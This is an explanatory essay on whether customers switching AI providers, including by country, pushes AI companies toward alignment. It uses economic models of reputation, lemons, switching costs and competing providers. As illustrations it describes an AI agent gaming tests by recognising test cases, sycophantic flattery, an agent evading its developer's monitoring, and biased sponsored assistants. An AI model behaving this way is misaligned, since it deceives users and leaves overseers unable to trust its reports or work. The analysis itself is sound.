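# Does consumer choice of AI provider by jurisdiction create pressure toward alignment?

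## What it would take for customers to discipline an AI company

Consumer choice of AI provider by jurisdiction means choosing an AI assistant partly by which company runs it and which government that company answers to. Suppose a translator in Berlin pays the American company OpenAI $20 a month for its assistant, ChatGPT. She dislikes OpenAI's work for the US military and American authorities' power to obtain her data, so she cancels and subscribes to the French company Mistral's assistant, costing OpenAI $20 a month. It is an open question whether departures like hers change what AI companies do, and whether those changes improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its users and the public have good reason to want.

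Market discipline is a change in a firm's behaviour caused by the loss, or feared loss, of customers. For it to push AI companies toward alignment, five links must all hold:

1. Users learn of the behaviour.
2. They care about it enough to weigh it against price and quality.
3. They leave, rather than grumble and stay.
4. The loss hurts the firm.
5. The firm responds by improving the thing the users objected to.

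Customer pressure shrinks at each step between a scandal and a cancellation. As an example with invented proportions, say a provider (a company that offers an AI model or assistant to users) has 100 million paying customers. If half of them hear of a scandal, a fifth of those mind it seriously, and a tenth of those cancel, the provider loses 100 million × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one million customers. That is one per cent of its customers, worth $240 million a year at $20 a month each. If fixing the problem costs more than that, a firm that looks only at its revenue will accept the loss.

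A company that is losing users can respond more cheaply than by fixing the cause of their complaint, even when the fix is cheap. It can cut its price, issue a statement or buy advertising. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), which summarises figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, put OpenAI's advertising spending in the first quarter of 2026 at about 800 per cent above its level a year earlier. Spending by Anthropic, the American company that makes the assistant Claude, rose by 1,184 per cent. Nothing links this spending to any particular complaint, but it does mean that both firms have a practised way of winning users without changing a model.

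### Exit and voice

The standard terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which calls leaving a firm "exit" and complaining to it "voice". The translator in Berlin uses exit when she cancels. If she also writes to OpenAI, signs a petition or fills in the box for her reason for leaving, she uses voice as well.

Exit costs the firm money, but a manager can't tell from a cancelled subscription whether the customer objected to a contract, found a better model elsewhere or ran short of cash. Voice gives the manager the reason but costs the firm nothing by itself. A boycott is roughly an attempt to combine the two, in which many customers leave together and publicly explain why.

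Hirschman did not think exit reliably made organizations improve. His starting puzzle was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad although shippers could send their goods by lorry. He thought the lorries were part of the problem because the customers who cared most about good service had switched to them, so the railway's managers no longer heard from those customers. The managers were not alarmed by the lost revenue either, because the state covered the railway's losses. An AI company funded partly by investors is also protected from lost revenue, though less so, since investors watch user numbers closely.

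He also described a case in which exit fails completely. If every firm in a market has the same defect, dissatisfied customers move from one firm to another. Each firm loses some customers but gains some from its rivals, so none has a net loss. This matters for AI wherever all the leading models share a fault.

### Three things a user might punish

Company conduct is what a provider does as a firm: its contracts, donations, data policies and safety commitments. One example is OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War, which set off a boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026.

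Visible model behaviour is what a user can notice in use, such as refusals or political slant. It includes sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, an assistant might call a weak business plan brilliant. The user may not recognise this as sycophancy at once, but the response they read contains the evidence.

Hidden model flaws are faults that an ordinary user cannot detect. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair a broken function, and the agent instead writes code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Because the tests pass, the programmer believes the function is fixed and may recommend the product.

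Evidence about how customers respond to a military contract, flattery or test-cheating does not carry over to the other two, because customers learn of each in a different way. They learn of a military contract from the news, without having to use the product, and of flattery by using it. They can learn of test-cheating only if specialists look for it and publish what they find, and someone reads it.

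Customers also have to care about misalignment, and their preferences can favor it instead. Many people enjoy praise, and an agent that cheats to pass tests looks more capable than an honest one that reports failure. Where customers prefer the misaligned product for reasons like these, more competition makes misalignment worse.

A company can cancel a contract quickly and without changing its model. A boycott that ended a military contract would therefore be good evidence that customers can change a company's conduct, but almost no evidence that they can reduce cheating by its model.

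Users who cannot inspect a model may treat the company's conduct as a proxy, reasoning that a firm that breaks its public promises may also test its models carelessly. If so, punishing bad conduct would indirectly reward careful training. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that well-behaved companies make models with fewer hidden flaws. It also gives a firm a reason to improve its reputation first, since that is what customers see.

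### What jurisdiction means

A provider's jurisdiction is the country whose laws and government can compel it. The location of its head office or servers is not a reliable guide to which country that is, though people often use one or the other.

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, serves European customers through an Irish subsidiary, and lets some business customers store their data in Europe. But the US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control in response to a valid order, wherever the data is stored. OpenAI must also follow European data protection law because it serves people in Europe. American and European authorities can therefore both compel OpenAI to act over the same conversation, and their demands may conflict.

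A user who wants to "leave" a country should know whether she is concerned about who can demand her data or who shaped the model, because these are separate matters. Mistral is French, but it also sells its models through Microsoft's cloud, and a customer who buys them there is dealing with an American company. DeepSeek is Chinese, keeps its app users' data in China, and falls under a 2017 law that requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. It also publishes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A Canadian who runs one on her own computer sends nothing to China, but if DeepSeek trained the model to avoid subjects that Chinese censors dislike, her copy will avoid them too.

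Complaints about jurisdiction also weaken the fifth link in a way that ordinary complaints do not. OpenAI can retrain its model if the translator objects to sycophancy, but it cannot repeal the CLOUD Act if she objects to that. It can lobby, store data locally or let customers hold the encryption keys, and any of these might address her worry about privacy, but none would make the model better aligned. Customers who leave over a country's law may strengthen a foreign competitor without giving the firm they left anything it could usefully fix.

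### The market in late 2026

Consumers who want to choose an AI assistant by country have few large ones to pick from. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing firm's compilation of estimates from the traffic analyst Similarweb, covers six American assistants and one Chinese assistant.

| Assistant | Provider | Country | Share of web visits, October 2025 | Share of web visits, October 2026 | Change in visits over the year |
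| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | United States | 73.1% | 56.6% | −2% |
| Gemini | Google | United States | 14.0% | 24.7% | +123% |
| Claude | Anthropic | United States | 2.3% | 11.7% | +536% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | China | 4.2% | 3.5% | +5% |
| Grok | xAI | United States | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | United States | 2.6% | 0.8% | −60% |
| Copilot | Microsoft | United States | 1.3% | 0.7% | −26% |

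The six American assistants took about 96 per cent of these visits. Mistral does not appear; Momentic counts only assistants with their own web domain and more than roughly 50 million visits a month. The list also leaves out Chinese-language assistants such as Doubao, which is larger in China than any of the seven, and Meta AI, which people use mostly inside Meta's apps. Still, most switching between the big names, such as from ChatGPT to Claude, is between companies in the same jurisdiction.

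How dominant ChatGPT remains depends on the measure. According to Huang, its share of unique users across apps and the web, as counted by Sensor Tower, first fell below half in March 2026, although this became public only with the firm's June report. Sunil (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s market share goes below 50% for the first time* that by the end of May ChatGPT's share was 46 per cent, Gemini's 27.7 and Claude's 10.3.

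ChatGPT's share of web visits has never fallen below half. It reached a low of 53.7 per cent in May, rose to 57.4 per cent in September and slipped to 56.6 per cent in October. The research firm Graphite counted website visits and app sessions together and put ChatGPT's share at more than 81 per cent in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Because this measure counts sessions rather than people, someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day is counted twenty times.

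A provider's share can also fall without any customers leaving, if some of them start using a second provider as well (multi-homing). Sunil reports Sensor Tower figures of over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These fit the published shares if the total is about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of every assistant's users, with a person who uses two assistants counted twice. If ten people use ChatGPT and four of them add Claude, ChatGPT's share counted this way drops from 100 per cent to 71, although all ten still use it.

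Something like this seems to explain much of the past year. ChatGPT's web visits fell by only 2 per cent, but its share of visits fell by 16.5 points as rivals grew. Its monthly app users in the US rose by 87 per cent over a year, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*.

The number of paying users is a better guide to what a company loses when customers leave. In December 2026 OpenAI announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes business plans, which are missing from the February figure of 50 million often cited beside it. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* also gives more than 9 million paying business users for February. With those included, the paying base grew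 by about 70 per cent in nine months rather than doubling. Claude has fewer users, but a larger share of them pay, 13 per cent according to Sunil.

The eleven-twelfths of ChatGPT's users who don't pay bring in little revenue. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, the company's advertising business was running at $2 billion a year before the late-November shopping season and $3 billion just after it. Spread over 1.1 billion non-paying users, that is two or three dollars each per year, against $240 for a $20 monthly plan. Very roughly, OpenAI would have to lose a hundred free users to lose as much revenue as it does from one cancelled subscription. Free users also matter as future subscribers and because investors look at the total user count, but OpenAI has to pay for the computing power they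 use. A mass deletion of free accounts would therefore hurt the company less than the number of deletions suggests.

### What would count as evidence

A convincing case of market discipline needs a measured loss, a change in the firm, and grounds for linking the two.

The loss has to be measured against what would otherwise have happened, which for a firm in a growing market may mean slower growth rather than shrinkage. OpenAI passed one billion users in the summer of 2026, after missing a goal of getting there early in the year. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) relayed that US media blamed competition. Customers who never arrived are as much a loss as customers who left, but they are harder to count and give no reasons. The effect of a boycott also has to be separated from trends already under way. On the app measure of another analytics firm,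 Apptopia, ChatGPT's share had dropped from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent by early 2026, before the boycott began, according to Fortune (2026). Crediting the boycott with the whole of the year's decline would therefore count users who had already left.

Causes are hard to separate even in good data. Claude's web visits rose by 24 per cent in October 2026, in the weeks after Anthropic released three new models. Momentic notes the timing and adds that visit data cannot show which release caused the gain. Visit data also cannot rule out a political motive. Ruling one out would take surveys of the people who switched, or a comparison with countries or customer groups that the controversy did not affect.

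When a company drops a policy in the same month that customers leave, those customers may credit themselves for a change caused by the company's own staff, a court or a regulator. Good evidence that the departures caused the change would be an internal document that mentions cancellations, or a quick reversal at one firm while similar firms under the same laws, which had no such departures, kept their policies.

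Customers can discipline a company without leaving it. If a company turns down an unpopular contract because it expects customers to leave, its user numbers will not dip. So the absence of a measured loss does not prove that customers have no power, but it counts as evidence of their power only if the firm's records or its managers' testimony show that the firm feared losing them.

Finally, the change has to be of the right kind. A rewritten contract is a change in company conduct, while less flattery in ordinary conversations is a change in visible model behaviour, which outsiders can check. For hidden model flaws, the evidence would have to be something like the model cheating less often on tests that the company did not design and could not train for, after the company lost customers who had somehow found out about the cheating.

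## Economic models of when losing customers improves a product

Since about 1970, economists have built models of when the threat of losing customers keeps a seller honest. The models' examples are used cars, repairs and orange juice, but their assumptions are explicit enough to check against the market for AI assistants.

### Why a firm protects its good name

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court or anyone else enforces promises about quality, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Customers share everything they learn at no cost, so a firm that passes off one bad product as a good one loses all its future sales.

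Even this isn't enough if competition has pushed the price down to what the good product costs to make. The firm then earns no profit on future sales, so customers can't punish it by leaving, and it cheats for the one-time gain. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm stays honest only if the present value of its profit on future sales exceeds the immediate gain from cheating, so the price has to stay above cost. They compare the excess to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

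Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper behind a much-cited 1983 article, worked out how large the excess must be. Let p be the price, c(q) the cost of the promised quality, c(q₀) the cost of the worst quality the firm can sell, and r the interest rate over the time customers take to find out. A firm that cuts quality and then quits the market earns p − c(q₀) once. A firm that keeps its promise earns p − c(q) now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c(q)) × (1 + r)/r today. Honesty pays if that stream is worth at least as much as the one-off gain, which rearranges to:

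p ≥ c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

So the firm needs a profit margin of r times what it could save by cheating. Shapiro then assumed that customers have only a chance d of discovering the true quality in each period, which raises the required margin to r/d times the saving. He gave safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase.

As an invented example, suppose a provider spends $15 a month to serve a subscriber carefully but could spend $10 by skimping on safety work, and the interest rate is 1 per cent a month.

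| Chance each month that users discover the skimping | Monthly margin needed to keep the provider careful |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | $0.05 |
| 10% | $0.50 |
| 1% | $5 |
| 0.1% | $50 |

A $20 plan leaves a margin of $5. That margin is easily enough to justify fixing a fault that users notice within weeks, and just enough to justify fixing one with a 1 per cent chance of discovery each month. It is far too small to justify fixing anything harder to discover. The same provider, with the same customers, could therefore have good reason to fix its assistant's needless refusals but no reason to fix its cheating on tests.

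A legal minimum standard makes reputation work better in this model, because a firm then saves less by cheating. If the law required every provider to spend at least $13 per subscriber, the saving would drop from $5 to $2 and every margin in the table would fall by 60 per cent.

AI companies differ from a steady manufacturer in ways that both strengthen and weaken the incentive to maintain quality. Klein and Leffler found that a firm that expects its sales to grow needs a smaller margin today, because it has more future profit to protect. A provider that earns little on each subscriber now may therefore still have reason to protect its reputation. Spending that a firm cannot recover also serves as collateral, since the firm loses the benefit when customers leave. For this reason, Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising as a sign that a firm will keep its promises. On their view, the advertising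 that OpenAI and Anthropic bought in early 2026 gave both companies more to lose, but it also gave them a way to replace users who left.

The mechanism breaks down if everyone knows when the firm will make its last sale. The firm will cut quality then, since it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality in the final period, so the firm has no reason to maintain quality in the period before that either, and so on back to the present. Uncertainty about the end date can preserve the incentive. An AI developer would be close to a last period if it believed it was about to build a system so far ahead of its rivals' that ordinary customers would stop mattering. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that if progress comes in sudden leaps, the reward for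 a leap depends little on market feedback, and market forces may do little for safety.

### Quality that buyers cannot judge

As the chance of discovery approaches zero, the margin in Shapiro's formula grows without limit. The best-known model of a market with almost no chance of discovery is Akerlof's (1970) *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which used-car owners know how good their cars are and buyers do not. Quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car should be sold.

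No price leads to a sale in this used-car market. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price drops, the better of those cars leave the market too, so at every price the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than its price.

The market for AI assistants hasn't collapsed, because users can judge much of what they pay for. Akerlof's argument still applies to the quality they can't judge. If users can't tell a careful developer's model from a careless developer's, the two sell at the same price and the careful developer bears the extra cost alone. Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge sellers by the group's average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group. A company that quietly makes its models more honest would raise trust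 in AI generally, including trust in rivals that did nothing.

Sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they are selling, but AI developers may not, since neural networks are hard to interpret and, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, a company can be overconfident about its own system. If buyers and developers were equally ignorant, there would be no lemons problem, but that would not make anyone pay developers to look for faults.

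Akerlof listed guarantees, licences and brand names as remedies. A brand lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying less in future, but this works only if she eventually learns that the product was poor. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts such goods with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which she can judge by drinking it. A car repair is a standard example of a credence good, because the owner knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Users can judge an AI assistant's tone by using it, as they would wine, but as with a car repair, they may never find out some things, such as whether it cheated on a test.

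Customers can still exert some pressure even if they judge quality poorly. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, modelled buyers who judge quality only imperfectly after use, and found that better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more. Suppose that code from one provider's agent breaks in 3 per cent of projects and code from another's in 2 per cent. The first provider will lose more customers, even though no programmer can tell from a single failure that the agent cheated on its tests. Customers could punish a hidden flaw this way, provided that it sometimes hurts them. They would have no reason to leave over an agent that evades its developer's monitoring while doing their work perfectly.

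Whether more competitors would raise quality depends on how well buyers can judge it. *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers* (Wolitzky, 2026) models sellers that charge the same fixed price and choose their quality, while buyers see a noisy signal of each seller's choice. Buyers give sellers the strongest incentive by picking the one with the best signal, as long as that signal is good enough. When there are more sellers, one that chooses low quality is less likely to have the best signal, so it gains less from that choice. Adding sellers eventually produces high quality if the signals are informative enough. If they are too noisy, quality stays low however many sellers there are, and buyers who expect this buy nothing.

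AI users would keep buying in that last case because they want the parts of the product they can see. The more likely result is a good product whose hidden part stays at minimum quality. So a trustworthy public test of the existing assistants would probably do more to reduce hidden flaws than adding a tenth assistant would.

### How many customers have to leave

Klein and Leffler assumed that every customer finds out and every customer goes. Dropping both assumptions gives a rough condition for market discipline:

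customers who notice × share of them who leave × profit each would have brought > cost of behaving better

The share should include only customers who leave because of the behaviour and would stay if the firm fixed it. The profit and the cost have to cover the same period.

Suppose that 5 million subscribers notice that an assistant flatters them. Each pays $240 a year, half of it profit, and would otherwise stay for ten years on average, so the provider loses $1,200 in profit for each one who leaves. Making the assistant more candid would cost $300 million, or 5 per cent of the $6 billion the provider would lose if all of them left. The change is therefore worth making financially only if more than 5 per cent would leave because of the flattery. If 4 per cent would leave, for example, the provider would lose $240 million, which is less than the change would cost.

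Some subscribers may like the flattery and cancel once it stops. If 150,000 did so, the cost would rise by $180 million to $480 million, and the break-even share would rise to 8 per cent.

The figure of ten years comes from retention, the share of customers who are still customers after a stated time. If 90 per cent of subscribers renew each year, a new subscriber's expected payments, ignoring interest, are:

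$240 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = $240 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $2,400

If only 45 per cent renew, the same sum is $240 ÷ 0.55, or about $436. Half of that, $218, is profit, so the fix would pay for itself only if the provider in the example would otherwise lose at least 27.5 per cent of the subscribers who noticed, rather than 5 per cent.

When retention is low, each customer who leaves over a scandal costs the provider less, because many customers would have left soon anyway. In this example, a scandal would have to drive out 5.5 times as large a share of customers to cost the provider as much when retention is 45 per cent rather than 90 per cent. Low retention is often taken as good news for consumer power because it suggests that people find leaving easy, and these customers may well leave more readily after a scandal too. We would need payment records to tell which case real subscribers are closer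 to.

Complaints about jurisdiction, like the Berlin translator's, are unlikely to meet the condition. OpenAI cannot repeal the CLOUD Act, so satisfying her would cost more than the company would lose from almost any plausible number of cancellations.

### Switching costs

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to investments that a customer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with another. For an AI assistant, these include stored conversations, saved instructions, connected accounts and the habit of phrasing requests in a way that works. Switching costs reduce the share of customers who leave, but because customers then stay longer, the seller loses more from each one who does leave.

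Economists disagree about the net effect of switching costs on competition. The older view is that firms offer new customers a bargain and then overcharge them once they are stuck, as with cheap printers and expensive ink. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) surveyed this literature in *Coordination and Lock-In* and judged that switching costs could raise or lower average prices but seemed more likely to raise them. A firm that must charge everyone the same price has to choose between exploiting its old customers and attracting new ones, and the more old customers it has, the more it gains from exploiting them. This "fat-cat" effect, as Klemperer calls it, gives smaller rivals room to win new users, so large market shares tend to shrink. Over the past year, ChatGPT kept nearly all its web visits while its rivals grew, which is consistent with this effect but equally consistent with Google and Anthropic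 having released better models.

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi challenged the older view in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006), a draft of their 2009 article. Some influential earlier models had assumed that a customer who buys once can never leave. In their model, products differ and customers sometimes switch between them, at a cost. Firms cut prices to win customers because a customer they win will probably stay, which gives her lasting value.

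In Dubé and colleagues' simulated market of two firms, average prices fell as switching costs rose from zero, and rose again only when those costs became large. Prices were still below their starting level when a customer had a 77 per cent chance of staying loyal. When the researchers made the firms ignore the future, even small switching costs raised prices, so the price cuts must have come from competition for future loyalty. They also used shoppers' purchases of orange juice and margarine to estimate switching costs, which came to 15 to 60 per cent of the price. Costs of that size lowered prices in their model, as did costs several times larger. Cabral (2008) argued in *Small Switching Costs Lead to Lower Prices* that the result holds fairly generally when switching costs are small.

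Telephone data suggest the opposite. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied what happened once American businesses could keep their toll-free numbers when changing phone companies. AT&T and MCI cut their prices, most of all on large contracts, whose holders had probably been the most locked in. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on how hard it is to switch. Buying a different margarine takes no effort, while a firm that loses its phone number has to reprint its advertisements and tell its customers. Leaving a free chatbot with no memory is closer to changing margarine, but leaving an agent with years of stored history and access to its user's email is closer to losing a phone number.

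All of this work measures competition by price. A provider competing for future loyalty could also improve its product, but it has reason to improve only what new customers can see before they become locked in. Moderate switching costs might therefore increase competition over speed, tone and features without reducing hidden flaws.

### The customer on the verge of leaving

A firm that responds to departures is responding to the particular customers who leave. Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) studies a monopoly that sets both the price and the quality of its product. The price the firm can charge depends on the customer who is only just willing to buy. That price doesn't reflect how much the firm's more committed customers value quality, so the firm has no reason to take their wishes fully into account.

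Suppose 100 subscribers each pay an AI provider $20 a month, of which $10 is profit. Sixty depend on the assistant and would pay $4 more for one that makes fewer errors. The other forty would pay at most $20 for the current assistant and $21 for the improved one. The improvement costs $2 per subscriber, or $200 a month in total, and is worth $280 a month to the subscribers, so the provider ought to make it. But if it raises the price by $1 and keeps everyone, its monthly profit drops from $1,000 to $900. If it raises the price by $4, the forty leave and its profit drops to $720. Both options reduce its profit, so the provider doesn't make the improvement.

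The direction of the pressure depends on which subscribers are wavering, and the result could reverse if they were the ones who cared most about errors. Hirschman's railway had already lost the shippers who cared most about good service. An AI provider whose wavering customers are casual users who enjoy praise has a reason to flatter, even if most of its subscribers would prefer accuracy, because those subscribers will stay either way. If its wavering customers are Europeans worried about privacy, it has a reason to please them out of proportion to their number. The problem is starkest under monopoly, but it arises for any firm with enough market power to set its own price. Selling several plans at different prices can ease it.

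### Harm to people who are not customers

Even when losing customers pushes a company to improve its product exactly as these models describe, the product can remain badly aligned, because customers have reason to leave only over problems that bother them. Scammers would be satisfied with an assistant that writes excellent scam messages, and their victims may never have had an account to cancel. If the company stopped the assistant from writing these messages, it would lose the scammers as customers.

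Economists call harms of this kind externalities, because they fall on people outside the transaction. Askell and colleagues illustrate them with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens whose brakes might fail. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is a clearer case, because the court buys it but its errors harm the defendant. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in preventing such harms, especially when they are too diffuse to trace to one firm or fall on future generations.

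They also argued that competition could make this worse. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its position by testing less and releasing sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. The companies may all end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products that none of them wanted. A price war has the same structure, except that customers gain from it.

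Askell and colleagues did not think a race to the bottom on safety was inevitable. Latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, which makes speed less valuable. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't race to the bottom, probably because regulation, liability and market forces together have raised the minimum level of safety. The argument also assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues meant this as a worst case, since many people who work in AI care about what they build.

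Customers may also leave a provider over harm to other people. Most of those who left ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War were not at risk from it themselves. But the number who leave depends on how many will accept some inconvenience for other people's sake, and it need not grow with the harm.

### Customers who want to hear that they are right

Customers can also reward inaccuracy. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assumed that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to please them. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper but no more accurate, because they all slant the same way. When readers disagree, newspapers split the audience and slant toward the extremes. Someone who read all of them could still form an unbiased view, but few people have the time.

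Readers may reward slant even if they want only the truth. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows why. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure a claim is true, and thinks her assistant is equally likely to be an expert that is always right or a guesser that answers at random. If it agrees with her, she should raise her estimate that it is an expert from 50 to 62 per cent, because an expert would agree with her 80 per cent of the time and a guesser only half the time. If it disagrees, she should cut her estimate to 29 per cent. Her reasoning is sound, but a provider that wants her business does best if its assistant agrees with her.

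Newspapers seem to respond to this kind of demand. According to The Economist's *A Biased Market*, a later study of American dailies by the same two economists found that readers' political views explained about a fifth of the papers' measured slant, while ownership explained almost none. Market discipline therefore shaped the papers' content, but it did not make them more accurate.

An AI assistant can agree with each user separately, whereas a newspaper has to print the same story for all its readers. Consulting several sources therefore helps less, since someone who shares a cherished opinion with three assistants may find that all three agree. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests that the problem is smaller when users can learn the truth in other ways. A programmer whose code crashes soon learns that the assistant was wrong to say it would work, but someone who asks whether a quarrel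 was their sister's fault may never find out if the answer was right.

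## Formal models of competing AI providers

The newspapers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model slant their stories only to sell copies. An AI provider may also want its users to do something, such as buy a sponsor's product or vote for a particular party. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition can protect a user even when every provider has such an aim, provided that the providers want to push users in sufficiently different directions.

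### What providers want and what they commit to

The model has one user and several providers. The user chooses an action a, such as prescribing a particular drug, and the best choice depends on a fact y that she doesn't know. Her utility u(a, y) measures how well things turn out for her. The providers have information about y, and each provider i has its own utility Uᵢ(a, y), which also depends on her action and on y.

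The game runs in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its assistant will respond to anything the user writes. Releasing a model with fixed parameters is the real-world equivalent.
2. The user learns all the rules and decides how to use the assistants.
3. She talks to one or more of them, updates her beliefs correctly, and acts.

Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, meaning sets of rules from which no provider can gain by changing its own rule alone. Their main condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and every fact:

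|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the providers' utilities has to match the user's utility to within a small error ε, but no single provider's utility has to be close to hers. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the providers' utilities.

Let V be the utility she would get from a single perfectly aligned provider. If the condition holds, she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium. The proof covers the case where she tests all the assistants and then uses only the best one, without further assumptions. It also covers the case where she consults all of them, if an aligned provider could lead her to the best action.

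### Two drug companies and a doctor

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with medical assistants that favour their sponsors' drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor has 100 patients, of whom 40 need drug A and 60 need drug B. She can't tell which patients need which drug, but an AI assistant can. She scores one point for each patient who gets the right drug. The makers of A and B each run an assistant, and each maker scores one point for each correct treatment plus two for each prescription of its own drug.

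If A's maker had no competitor, its assistant would recommend A for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 of the 60 who don't. Its recommendations of A would be right half the time, which is just often enough for the doctor to follow them. She would treat 60 patients correctly, no more than if she had given everyone B.

The doctor can now choose the more accurate of the two assistants. Each time a patient who needs B gets A, B's maker scores three points less than if the patient had received B, and A's maker scores one point more. The reverse holds when a patient who needs A gets B. If one company switched to fully honest advice, the companies' combined score would therefore rise by two points for every error it removed. At least one company must gain from that, so it has a reason to offer honest advice and win the doctor over, which makes an outcome without errors the only stable one.

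The general proof works the same way. In this example, the two companies' scores average to the doctor's own score plus one point per patient, whatever she prescribes, so the biases cancel exactly and ε is zero.

### When every provider leans the same way

Suppose instead that A's maker sponsors both assistants, so both score two points for each prescription of A. If both recommend A for 80 patients, neither gains by becoming honest, because correcting the 40 errors would win over the doctor but lower the provider's score by 40 points. She still gets only 60 treatments right, and adding more assistants with the same sponsor would not help her. Honest advice from both would also be stable, since neither could then mislead her on its own, but nothing pushes them toward it. This resembles Hirschman's case of a defect that every firm shares.

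This model leaves out subscription income. A provider gains nothing from being chosen in itself, and it still benefits or suffers from what the user does if she chooses another provider. The theorem therefore describes competition for influence rather than market discipline through lost revenue.

Adding revenue to the example changes the result. Suppose the doctor's account is worth 15 points to whichever provider has it, and she notices when one assistant makes at least 10 fewer errors than the other. The provider without her account can win it by cutting its errors from 40 to 30, giving up 10 points to gain 15. Its rival can then win her back by cutting to 20, and so on until both are honest. If she notices only differences of 20 or more, the provider would have to give up 20 points to gain 15. Customers can therefore correct a bias that all providers share, but only if they notice when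 a provider reduces it and their business is worth more to the provider than what it gives up with each reduction.

### What the user has to know

The theorem's most doubtful assumption for alignment is that the user knows how each assistant behaves and draws the right conclusions from its answers. She can still be deceived about the world, but she always knows how far to trust each assistant. This is roughly plausible for behaviour she sees every day, but it fails for hidden flaws.

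Collina and colleagues relax part of this by letting her make mistakes. In this version she reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. Her information and the AI's must also overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. Her expected utility is then at least:

OPT − 2ε − estimation error − log(number of actions)/λ

OPT is what she would get if she knew everything that she and the providers know between them, and λ measures how reliably she picks the best-looking action. The estimation error shrinks very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions, a 1 per cent chance of failure and utility on a scale from 0 to 1, reducing the error's basic term to 0.1 takes about 600 trillion rounds of conversation. The error may shrink far faster in real conversations, but this worst-case bound offers no practical assurance.

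Consulting several assistants protects users only if the providers expect it and adjust to one another. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's utility is the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the condition holds exactly, but each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence lawyer presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone.

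The researchers also tested whether a weighted average of flawed models can come close to a person's values. They had GPT-4.1 mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's values. They reworded the prompt 100 times to create 100 slightly misaligned "providers". The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. For real people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71 per cent. But rewording a prompt mostly produces scattered errors, which tend to cancel out. Averaging would not remove a bias caused by a commercial interest that the whole industry shares.

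In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and most of the markets improved significantly when a second provider joined.

When everything works, the result is still alignment with the user alone, even if that user is a scammer.

### Would providers from different countries help?

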